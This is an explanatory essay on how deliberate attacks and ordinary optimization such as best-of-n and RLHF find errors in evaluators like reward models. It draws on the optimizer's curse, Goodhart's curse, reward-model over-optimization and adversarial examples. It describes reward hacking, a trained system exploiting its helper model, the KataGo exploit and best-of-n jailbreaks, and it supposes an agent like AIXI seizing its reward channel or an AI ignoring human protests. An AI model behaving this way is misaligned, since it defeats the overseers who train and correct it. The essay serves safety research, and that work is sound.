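# Deliberate Attacks and Ordinary Optimization as Ways of Finding an Evaluator's Errors

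## What is an evaluator's error, and how can a search find one?

An evaluator is any procedure that gives an option a score, such as a teacher's marking scheme, a spam filter, a suite of tests for a computer program, or a neural network that grades written answers. People choose by an evaluator's scores because judging every option carefully would take too much work. The evaluator makes an error when its score differs from what the option is really worth, and a search through many options can end on one of these errors. An attacker deliberately looks for an option with a good score and a low worth, as a spammer does when he rewords a message until the filter lets it through. An optimizer only seeks or keeps whatever scores highest, and it may find the same errors without aiming to. The study of attackers is called adversarial machine learning and has produced many methods and results. It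 is much less clear how many of those results hold for optimizers.

### A score, a true value and an error

A chatbot's makers may score its answers with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human preferences. The model takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number. If S is that number and R is what the answer is really worth, the model's error is E = S − R.

Suppose a user asks what year a certain bridge opened. One answer gives the right year in five words. Its true value R is 1.0 and the reward model gives it a score S of 0.8, so its error E is −0.2. Another answer gives the wrong year in three well-written paragraphs about the bridge's engineers. Its R is −1.0 and its S is 1.5, so its E is 2.5. Choosing the answer with the higher score therefore gives the user the wrong year. An answer with a negative E may be passed over when it should have been chosen, while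 an answer with a large positive E tends to be chosen.

The subtraction only makes sense if S and R share a scale, and reward models have no fixed scale. Adding 5 to every score changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the OpenAI team that built InstructGPT, an early assistant, therefore shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by the team's labelers averaged zero.

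R is even harder to obtain. The best stand-in is usually a human judgement, but human raters are evaluators too and make errors of their own. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which looked to the rater like a grasp. Raters also disagree with each other. Those who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided these problems by replacing the human rater with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores are R by definition. Other reward models, trained on the gold model's labels, supply S, so the error can be measured for every answer. As they acknowledge, this setup leaves out any gap between a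 rater's label and what people actually want.

### From preference pairs to a trained chatbot

The InstructGPT team took its training procedure largely from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which labelers saw pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and chose the better one. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number r. For each pair, training lowers −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore gives the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

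This procedure does not determine how the model scores kinds of answers that no labeler saw. Even on kinds that labelers did see, the model can acquire a bias that they do not share. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edit also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. For that model, E tended to rise with length.

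The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the base policy is the model before any selection or training on S. Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base policy. A larger n raises the expected score but takes more computation.

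Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The next round starts from the adjusted chatbot. Developers still work this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, trains against a public reward model and subtracts from the score a penalty proportional to the answer's length, which should also work against the kind of bias just described.

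Stiennon and colleagues added another penalty, for moving away from the base policy, to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its answers close to the kind the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that scores far from the training data deserve less trust. When they optimized harder, their labelers liked the answers less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. The stage at which S keeps rising while R falls is called over-optimization.

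The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the base policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it is measured in nats. If the new policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the base policy gave that answer once in 10,000 times, the divergence is log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

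For best-of-n, researchers commonly compute the distance from the base policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. But *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a base policy with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can never get further than log 2 from this policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when every answer is so rare that n draws hardly ever repeat one, which should be true far more often for long answers than for one-word answers.

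### Adversarial examples and what the searcher can see

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the classic one. It starts with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value up or down by the same tiny amount, about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. To a person the picture still shows the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. If that confidence is treated as a score for the claim "this is a gibbon", then S is 0.993, R is 0, and the error is nearly as large as it can be.

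The effect depends on the direction of each nudge, which Goodfellow and colleagues took from the gradient. For every pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change makes the classifier's answer worse. Their explanation is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If the picture has d pixels, the weights have average size m, and every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε × m × d. That shift grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has almost no such effect, because on average its pushes cancel.

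Goodfellow and colleagues needed the classifier's weights to compute the gradient, but not every searcher has them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker has little or none, though a black-box attacker may still be able to submit inputs and read the resulting labels or confidence scores. The term black-box covers both a searcher with score-only access, who can submit any input and read its score but sees no weights or gradients, and a searcher with no access, who cannot test any inputs before making one real attempt.

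An attacker who can't see a classifier's gradient can still search for its errors, because an example that fools one classifier often fools others with different designs. The attacker can make adversarial examples on their own model and hope that they also fool the target. If the attacker can see the labels the target assigns, they can do better by training a substitute model to imitate it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that hiding the gradient therefore doesn't correct any misclassified images, and only removes some of the attacker's clues about where to find them.

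Best-of-n and RLHF are both searches with score-only access to the evaluator. Best-of-n requires only knowing which of the n answers scored highest. In RLHF, the training algorithm receives only the reward model's score for each answer. But Stiennon and colleagues, and later the InstructGPT team, initialized PPO's value function (the component that predicts future reward) from the reward model's weights, so training did use some of the evaluator's internals, though only to predict scores.

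### Right on 9,999 answers and wrong on one

An evaluator can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong somewhere. Suppose a grader scores answers to a single question, and the base policy is equally likely to give any of 10,000 answers. For 9,999 of them, S equals R and lies between 0 and 5. For the last one, R is 0 and S is 10. The grader's average error is 0.001 points. Someone who tests it on 1,000 answers drawn at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake, even though the wrongly graded answer gets the highest score.

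The example is extreme, but the pattern has appeared in real systems. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers that do very well on a test set to a "Potemkin village", because they work on naturally occurring data but fail on improbable inputs. *R-Align* (2026) reports an experiment on two graders of text that had done about equally well on the standard benchmarks. The researchers used each grader to supervise RLHF, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On a combined measure of general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks, the policy trained with the first grader kept improving, while the other policy's performance collapsed. The experiment covers only one pair of graders and does not show that rare answers were to blame, but it does show that two evaluators with similar average accuracy can behave quite differently under a search.

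Part of the reason may be how benchmarks count errors. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, and it treats all wrong orderings as equally harmful. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some wrong orderings don't harm training and a few help it. Versions of the measure that account for harm usually correlated better with the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

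How soon would a search come upon the last answer? For best-of-n the exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derived settle it. The last answer has the highest score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns the overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% |

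No step of this procedure involves looking for an error, since answers are drawn blindly and selected by S alone. An attacker who could read the grader's weights might need far fewer tries, but might not if nothing in the weights pointed to the one bad answer. RLHF is harder to compare with blind drawing, because each round of training changes which answers the chatbot is likely to give next. If high scores cluster around the overrated answer, training could move towards it much faster than blind drawing would, but if that answer stands alone, the other answers' scores don't indicate where it is. Real chatbots also have vastly more than 10,000 possible answers, with very unequal probabilities, and nobody knows beforehand which of them the evaluator overrates. Would a search that never looks for the overrated answer still find it, and how soon?

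## How does looking for errors differ from looking for high scores?

In the example of the 10,000 answers, the one answer that the grader overrated also had the highest score, so best-of-n and an attacker would both have picked it. But an evaluator can overrate a harmful answer by a wide margin and still score it below a good one. An attacker and an optimizer will then pick different answers, even if they search the same list with the same evaluator.

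### Two objectives and four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the right dose of a medicine, and it has three possible answers. A is correct and complete. B is correct, slightly less complete and more pleasantly written. C confidently recommends a dangerous dose. R is negative for harmful answers.

| Answer | R | E | S = R + E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| C | −5 | 10 | 5 |

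The optimizer maximizes S over all the answers and returns B. The attacker maximizes S over only the answers with a low R, say below zero, and returns C. Because of the evaluator's errors, the optimizer returns an answer whose true value is one point lower than A's, but the user still gets sound advice.

We now add D, which recommends the same dangerous dose and cites invented clinical trials to support it. Its R is −5 and its E is 15, so its S is 10. Both the optimizer and the attacker return D.

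The optimizer maximizes the score S(x) over every option x. The attacker maximizes S(x) only over bad options, those whose true value R(x) is at most r, where r is the highest true value that still counts as bad. The two searches return the same option if a bad option has the highest score of all, and different options if a good one does.

Let g be the good option with the highest score and d a bad option. Then d wins when R(d) + E(d) > R(g) + E(g), which rearranges to

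E(d) − E(g) > R(g) − R(d).

The right-hand side is the good option's lead in true value. The optimizer returns a bad option when that option's error exceeds this lead plus any error the evaluator makes in the good option's favour. B leads C and D by 12 points in true value and has an error of 2, so a bad answer worth −5 needs an error above 14. C's error of 10 is too small, and D's error of 15 is just large enough. A bad answer needs a larger error when better good answers are available. If the chatbot could also give an answer with an R of 12 and an E of 0, the optimizer would return that answer, but the attacker would still return D.

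Defining the attacker instead as someone who maximizes E would create two problems. The largest error may be on an option that nobody would choose, such as an answer with an R of −30 and an E of 20, which has a score of −10. It may also be on an excellent answer, where it does no harm. Maximizing S among the bad options avoids both problems, but the attacker must know which options are bad. A spammer knows that his message is spam, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed their panda photograph so little that it had to remain a photograph of a panda. An optimizer doesn't need to know which options are bad because it uses only S.

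C is still dangerous when an evaluator accepts everything that scores at least some threshold. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a regulator who does this. (Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.) A spam filter works the same way. If the pass mark is 5, then A, B and C all get through, and an attacker who submits C succeeds even though two better answers outscore it. An optimizer that keeps only the top score would not return C. Much of adversarial machine learning studies classifiers, where the attacker only has to cross a boundary. A high success rate there doesn't by itself show that any bad option would outscore all the good ones.

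Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online wiki on AI alignment, gives a reason to treat strong optimization as if it were an intelligent opponent. Expecting a certain result from a criterion means claiming that every other possible result scores lower on it, just as cryptographers have to claim that every attack their opponents can think of will fail. The entry gives the example of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that a drive to compress sensory data better would lead an AI to do science and make art. Science does help to compress data, but a system could score much higher by setting up a device that encrypts long streams of zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random until the key arrives, and then they compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had in effect compared only some of the possible results and missed this one.

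Arbital describes this way of thinking as similar to the security mindset but not identical, because a well-built AI is not an adversary. A commenter on the entry accepted the caution that a maximizer might maximize very well, but considered the assumption that training may produce a malicious system considerably more speculative. The inequality above supports the caution about strong maximizers but has no bearing on malice. Whether a system's intent to fool its evaluator matters is a separate dispute.

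### What the word "adversarial" runs together

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it is meant to track. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the extremal kind, selection moves into a region where the relation between score and goal no longer holds. Selection alone can cause both of these. The causal kind requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and the adversarial kind requires another agent with different goals.

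*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of this list, accepts "adversarial" as a good category but finds it extremely broad beside the others and tries to subdivide it. Its author had also once worried that this category depends on who is acting, while the regressional and extremal kinds have statistical definitions, but has more or less come to accept mixing the two approaches. Manheim replied that every failure among several agents is really a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, the label "adversarial" mostly describes how an error came to be exploited, not the error itself. A comparison of attackers with optimizers has to separate the searcher's objective, its access to the evaluator, the options it can reach and what happens after someone repairs an error.

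People who look like attackers may have the same objective as an ordinary optimizer. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as adversarial, but the breeders were maximizing their reward and didn't need to want more cobras in the world.

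In their model of what they call Campbell's law, the agent's objective is more like an attacker's. The regulator's score is true value plus an error, and the agent, who knows this, favours options for which the error multiplied by the agent's own payoff is large. The regulator then selects options with high scores, which tend to contain large errors, and the agent has arranged for large errors to go with large payoffs. A contractor could do this to a city that ranks bids by a points scheme, without altering the scheme or making the final choice, by submitting only bids whose most profitable features the scheme overrates.

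Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the evaluator. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves they measured might not hold for models that could. By their definition, the over-optimization they measured was not adversarial.

How much access someone has to an evaluator doesn't depend on whether they are looking for errors or high scores. A spammer who can't test his message before sending it is an attacker with almost no access to the filter, while a training run that follows the evaluator's gradient has full access but is only optimizing for a high score.

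The biggest difference is often which outputs each search can reach. Someone attacking a reward model directly can type in any string, while best-of-n can only return an answer that the base policy happened to write. The LessWrong post *where does adversarial pressure come from* raises this point against a common picture in which one component generates plans and another evaluates them. In that picture, a generator that proposes every possible plan will propose one that the evaluator wrongly approves. The post questions why anyone would build such a generator instead of one that proposes plans similar to past plans. It sees the danger in a system that gets better at working out what is true, because such a system will run into any safety assumption that is false. For example, developers might delete something harmful from the training data and leave a gap from which a capable learner can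 infer what was there. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how far a generator of familiar plans would protect a faulty evaluator.

Some designs have no such limit, and the agent can change the evaluator itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general agent, maximizes a number that arrives on a reward channel, which Hutter imagined AIXI's makers would control. According to Arbital, his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get a higher number by seizing the channel than by pleasing its makers.

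A search may also miss options that are available to it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* retells the case of an agent learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards were hard to earn, so the agent learned to walk straight out and finish with a score of 0. Higher scores were possible, but training didn't find them. An optimizer can miss D in the same way.

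Suppose the developers find D and subtract 6 points for invented citations, so that its score falls to 4. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the new best option may then be the one most similar to D that escapes the penalty. If the chatbot can also write an answer that vaguely mentions "recent studies", with an R of −5 and an E of 14.5, that answer now has the highest score, 9.5. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes that such an answer may be just as dangerous as the one the developers blocked. The optimizer has only taken the highest score again, though it may look like an opponent dodging the repair. After a better repair, when no bad answer scores above 9, the optimizer goes back to B, while an attacker moves on to C and may study the repair itself for weaknesses.

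### Ability and incentive

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the attacker's point of view to the training of AI systems. Most plans for making an AI behave as intended use a "helper" system, such as a reward model, to train or check the "main" system. The FAR.AI researchers rated five families of plans on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. The ratings, which they call a "subjective risk matrix", are their judgements rather than measurements.

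| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI systems help people to judge work, for example by debating it | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning: the main system copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low–medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification: a system that imitates people gains ability by putting questions to copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
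| Auditing tools that test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low–medium |

A searcher's ability depends on its computing power, which could range from single passes through the main system's network to a large cluster, and on its knowledge of the helper. Here "black box" means the searcher has only a general idea of how the helper might work, "gray box" means it can query the helper, and "white box" means it has the helper's weights and code. NIST's "black-box" can include an attacker who submits inputs and reads scores, which would be "gray box" here, so different papers may label the same searcher differently.

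The main system's incentive to exploit the helper depends mainly on whether the helper's output is a training signal. In RLHF it is, so the researchers regard exploiting the helper as part of the main system's training objective. Imitation only requires matching the demonstrations, and the nearest thing to exploitation is copying them too closely. The researchers rate amplification high on ability, because the system knows its own weaknesses, but low on incentive, because it does better by avoiding questions that would make it fail. An auditing tool gives no training signal, but developers may respond to its verdict by aborting a run or changing its settings and trying again, which introduces some optimization against the tool.

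The table describes a main system with abilities and incentives, but the researchers note that in practice the "adversary" might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, and it has no knowledge of the helper and no aims of its own. On this reading, "incentive" means the training procedure's objective, and "ability" means access together with the computing power behind the search.

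The high rating for RLHF's incentive also depends on a condition missing from the table. RLHF rewards high S, so it rewards a bad answer over a good one only if the bad answer's error is large enough. Without D, training would favour B. The researchers expect something like D because their best guess is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. Their strongest example is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but this had not removed the weakness. The result is good evidence that serious errors survive in very strong systems, but it comes from a search aimed at one target, and ordinary play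 had apparently not turned up the same error.

The table also leaves out repairs. In RLHF, people can score the main system's newest answers and retrain the reward model on them. The FAR.AI researchers think this helps but see a significant risk that the main system would find new errors faster than people could correct them. Whether people can keep up should depend on how much the reward model learns from each correction. If it learns only about the corrected answer, people may have to correct many nearly identical ones.

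### What the comparison predicts

If optimizers behave enough like attackers, a developer could use an attack as a cheap forecast of what training will find. If they don't, the same attack would lead the developer to distrust an evaluator that works well in use. Each kind of evidence should come out differently in the two cases:

| Evidence | If the analogy holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing harder for S | R eventually falls, as the search reaches bad options with large enough errors | R keeps rising or levels off, with losses like that of choosing B over A |
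| Searching with scores alone | Bad options with high scores turn up within the number of tries that a training run makes | The search needs gradients, or far more tries |
| Filtering ordinary inputs | Some unaltered inputs already carry large errors | Large errors appear only on inputs that someone constructed |
| Evaluators that do well on fixed tests | They fail under training as well as under attack | They fail under attack but hold up in training |
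| An attack and a training run on one evaluator | Both end on the same kinds of option | They end on different kinds |
| Repairing the errors found | The next training run finds a close variant | A few repairs are enough to bring training back to good options |
| Guarantees against small changes to an input | They also limit what an optimizer can find | They limit only the attacker, because the optimizer's options lie far from any reference input |

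The rows need not agree, since an optimizer may have the same access to the evaluator as an attacker but be able to reach different options. Successful and failed attacks also provide different evidence about optimizers. An attacker usually has more options than an optimizer. If an exhaustive attack finds no bad option that outscores the good ones, an optimizer choosing among the same good options and only some of the bad ones can't find one either. Real attacks are rarely exhaustive, though, and one that fails may just be a poor attack. A successful attack doesn't show that an optimizer would ever reach the option it found, so a bad answer from an ordinary training run is stronger evidence about other training runs than the same answer from an attacker.

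## Why does picking the highest score also pick errors?

An option can score well because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the highest of many scores is usually due to both. An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring option therefore usually ends up with an overrated one, though it isn't searching for errors. This happens even if the evaluator's score for each option is right on average.

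### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A company estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that if many teams of analysts repeated the work, their errors on any one project would average zero. The company should then expect a project it picked before seeing the estimates to be worth its estimate on average, but it should expect the project with the highest estimate to be worth less, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

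In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate comes from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. Choosing the option with the highest estimate loses nothing, since all the options are equally good, but someone who expected 1.54 gets 0.

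Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let k be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then

S(k) − R(k) ≥ S(k) − R(b) ≥ S(b) − R(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as k, and the second because k scores at least as high as b. The last expression is the error on b. The choice of b doesn't depend on the scores, so the error on b averages zero, and the error on k must average zero or more. The average error on k is exactly zero only if b always gets the top score. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

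The disappointment is smaller when the options are further apart. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −1, 0 and 1. The best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment was 0.54. With values of −3, 0 and 3, it was 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the 0.54 figure, originally printed as 0.22, after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

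How much picking the highest score also picks errors depends partly on whether the options share their errors. If analysts overestimate the oil in a field, every plan for developing that field benefits from the same mistake, and the ranking may not change. Likewise, a reward model that overrates all answers equally does not harm best-of-n selection, but one that overrates long answers does.

### Goodhart's curse

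Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the optimizer's curse combined with Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's Curse* he argues that a powerful AI that maximizes a proxy for human values will tend to reach outcomes the proxy overrates. He compares the AI to a wish-granting genie that seeks only very large values of the proxy, where an upward error is unusually likely. The genie need not be evil or know what the wisher meant for this to happen.

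One of his examples shows that the curse can lead to bad choices as well as disappointment. Five actions are each worth 10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate averages about 12 among the good actions and about 96 among the bad ones, so someone who picks the action with the highest of the ten estimates picks a bad one about 90% of the time. The chosen action is worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 for an action picked at random.

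Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are worth. Suppose the chooser knows how noisy each estimate is, and knows that actions of this kind are worth −5 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the chooser treats everything as normally distributed, Bayes' rule pulls every estimate towards −5, and pulls noisy ones much more strongly. An estimate of 96 with a standard deviation of 100 drops to about −3, while an estimate of 12 with a standard deviation of 2 hardly moves, so the chooser now picks a good action.

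With the right prior, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get such a prior, and Yudkowsky objects that a search over very many options would find any mistakes in it. In the example, a chooser who wrongly believed that one of the bad actions had a precise estimate would barely correct that estimate, and the action would win whenever the estimate happened to be high. A rough correction for noise would still be better than none in the ten-action case, but the correction has errors of its own, and those errors matter more as the search widens.

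Yudkowsky also separates errors that an AI can remove by learning from errors that it can't. Suppose its designers tell it to maximize whatever human brains most want. At first it can only guess what that is, but its guesses improve as it learns about brains. Learning doesn't help if the designers' definition was wrong. In his example, the AI takes human warnings seriously while it is unsure of its goal. Once it works out that the definition favours giving people heroin, it no longer treats their protests as evidence about that goal. A wider or better-informed search may therefore find a flaw in the definition that a narrower or less informed one missed.

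He concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, but says it is mild when S and R are jointly normal and positively correlated, because taking the highest S is then still the best way to get a high R. Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, a comment on the article, suggests that the harmful conditions generally hold if a neural network estimates some high-level feature of its input and an AI can alter the input to raise the estimate. This is the problem of adversarial examples. The suggestion seems right for a search that can construct any input, but best-of-n can't do that.

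### The normal case in numbers

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as subject to the winner's curse seen in auctions. We can calculate how much of the winning score is error when R and the error E are normally distributed. Suppose that across the base policy's answers to a question, R and E are independent and both have mean 0, R has variance 1, and E has standard deviation σ. Then S = R + E has variance 1 + σ².

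If an answer has a score of s, its expected true value is s / (1 + σ²). This is the usual straight-line prediction of one normal variable from another, with a slope equal to their covariance (here 1) divided by the variance of S. The rest of the score is error. Now let m be the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The answer that best-of-n returns has, on average,

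S = m√(1 + σ²),  R = m / √(1 + σ²),  E = mσ² / √(1 + σ²).

The value of m comes from an integral. A draw with value x is the highest if the other n − 1 draws all fall below x, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Weighting x by this probability and by the normal density φ(x), and allowing for n draws that could each be the highest, gives

m = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

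The table uses the exact integral. Many people approximate it with √(2 log n), which is too high at ordinary values of n. For n = 10,000, the approximation gives 4.29, but DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) computed m as 3.85 in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*. They recommend against using the approximation unless n is "fantastically large".

| n | m | S and R if σ = 1 | S and R if σ = 3 |
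|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 and 1.09 | 4.87 and 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 and 1.77 | 7.93 and 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 and 2.72 | 12.18 and 1.22 |

When σ = 1, half of the winning score is error, and when σ = 3, nine-tenths of it is. These shares don't change with n. A larger search finds larger errors but also better answers, so in both cases the user is better off with n = 10,000 than with n = 100, though the gain is small for a hundred times the work. If errors have a heavier tail than the normal distribution, the true value of the winning answer can stop rising as n grows and then fall.

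These are averages, and individual choices vary a lot when the evaluator is noisy. With σ = 3 and n = 100, the chosen answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base policy 99% of the time but is actually better only about 72% of the time. About one time in five, it is worse than the base policy's average answer. A developer who watched only S would see it rise to 7.9 and overestimate the improvement tenfold.

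### Only the ranking counts

Best-of-n uses scores only to rank answers, so its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the scores are normally distributed. We can replace each score with its quantile u, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. If no two answers tie, the quantile of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density nuⁿ⁻¹.

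The density piles up close to 1 as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with n = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. The average true value of the winner is

∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du,

where Q(u) is the average true value of answers at quantile u. A benchmark that averages over all answers gives the top 1% almost no weight, so it can miss a defect that affects nearly half of what best-of-64 returns.

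The integral depends only on ranks, so an evaluator's error matters only if it moves an answer past others. In the medicine example, the dangerous answer D won with a score of 10. If the evaluator had given it 1,000, best-of-n would have returned it just as often. Capping or compressing extreme scores therefore doesn't protect best-of-n unless the cap creates ties.

The same density gives the usual formula for the KL divergence. The base policy's quantiles have density 1, so the divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which equals log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Real policies can repeat answers, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula then overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. For 10,000 equally likely answers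 and n = 10, that is at most 0.018 nats.

The formula doesn't depend on how good the evaluator is. Best-of-100 moves 3.6 nats from the base policy whether σ is 1 or 3, and it would move just as far if S were pure noise and R didn't improve. The KL divergence measures how strongly best-of-n selects, so a developer needs other evidence to know how much of the gain in S is error.

### How much selection can raise a rare answer

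In the example of the 10,000 answers, best-of-100 returns the one overrated answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. There is a general limit on this kind of growth. Let p be the probability that the base policy gives a certain answer. Best-of-n can't return the answer unless it appears among the n draws. It fails to appear with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(best-of-n returns the answer) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

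The last step holds because each draw has probability p of being the answer, and the chance that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The proof also works for a class of answers, with p as the probability of the class. If the base policy gives some kind of dangerous medical advice once in a million answers, best-of-100 gives it at most once in 10,000 answers, however badly the evaluator overrates it. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so it can never return an answer that the base policy would never write.

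Only an answer with the highest score comes close to the limit at every n. Suppose a bad answer has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and 1% of answers, all of them good, score above it. According to the exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derived, best-of-n returns the bad answer with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.9899ⁿ. This probability peaks at n of about 100, at 0.37%, which is 37 times the base rate. By n = 1,000 it has fallen to about 0.0004%, because the draws almost certainly include a better-scoring answer. Moderate selection therefore makes an answer like this, such as the dangerous answer C in the medicine example, more common, while heavy selection nearly eliminates it.

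A developer can also use the bound to work out how much testing is needed. To guarantee that best-of-64 returns a dangerous answer at most once in 1,000 times, the base policy's own rate must be below about 1 in 64,000. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would have to check about 192,000 of the base policy's answers and find no dangerous one. Running best-of-64 and checking only its winners requires far fewer checks. About 3,000 clean winners would support the same conclusion about best-of-64, though producing them still takes 192,000 draws. Neither test gives much evidence about larger n. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers in the pool, since a defect in the top 1 in 10,000 has almost no effect until n is in the thousands.

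The bound applies to attackers too. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers have used best-of-n to jailbreak chatbots, which means getting them to give answers that their makers tried to prevent. An attacker who draws n answers from a fixed policy has at most an np chance of seeing a forbidden answer. A developer who draws n answers from the same policy in search of a helpful one has the same chance of seeing the forbidden answer by accident. The developer will return it if the evaluator ranks it first, whether or not the language model or the evaluator has any intent.

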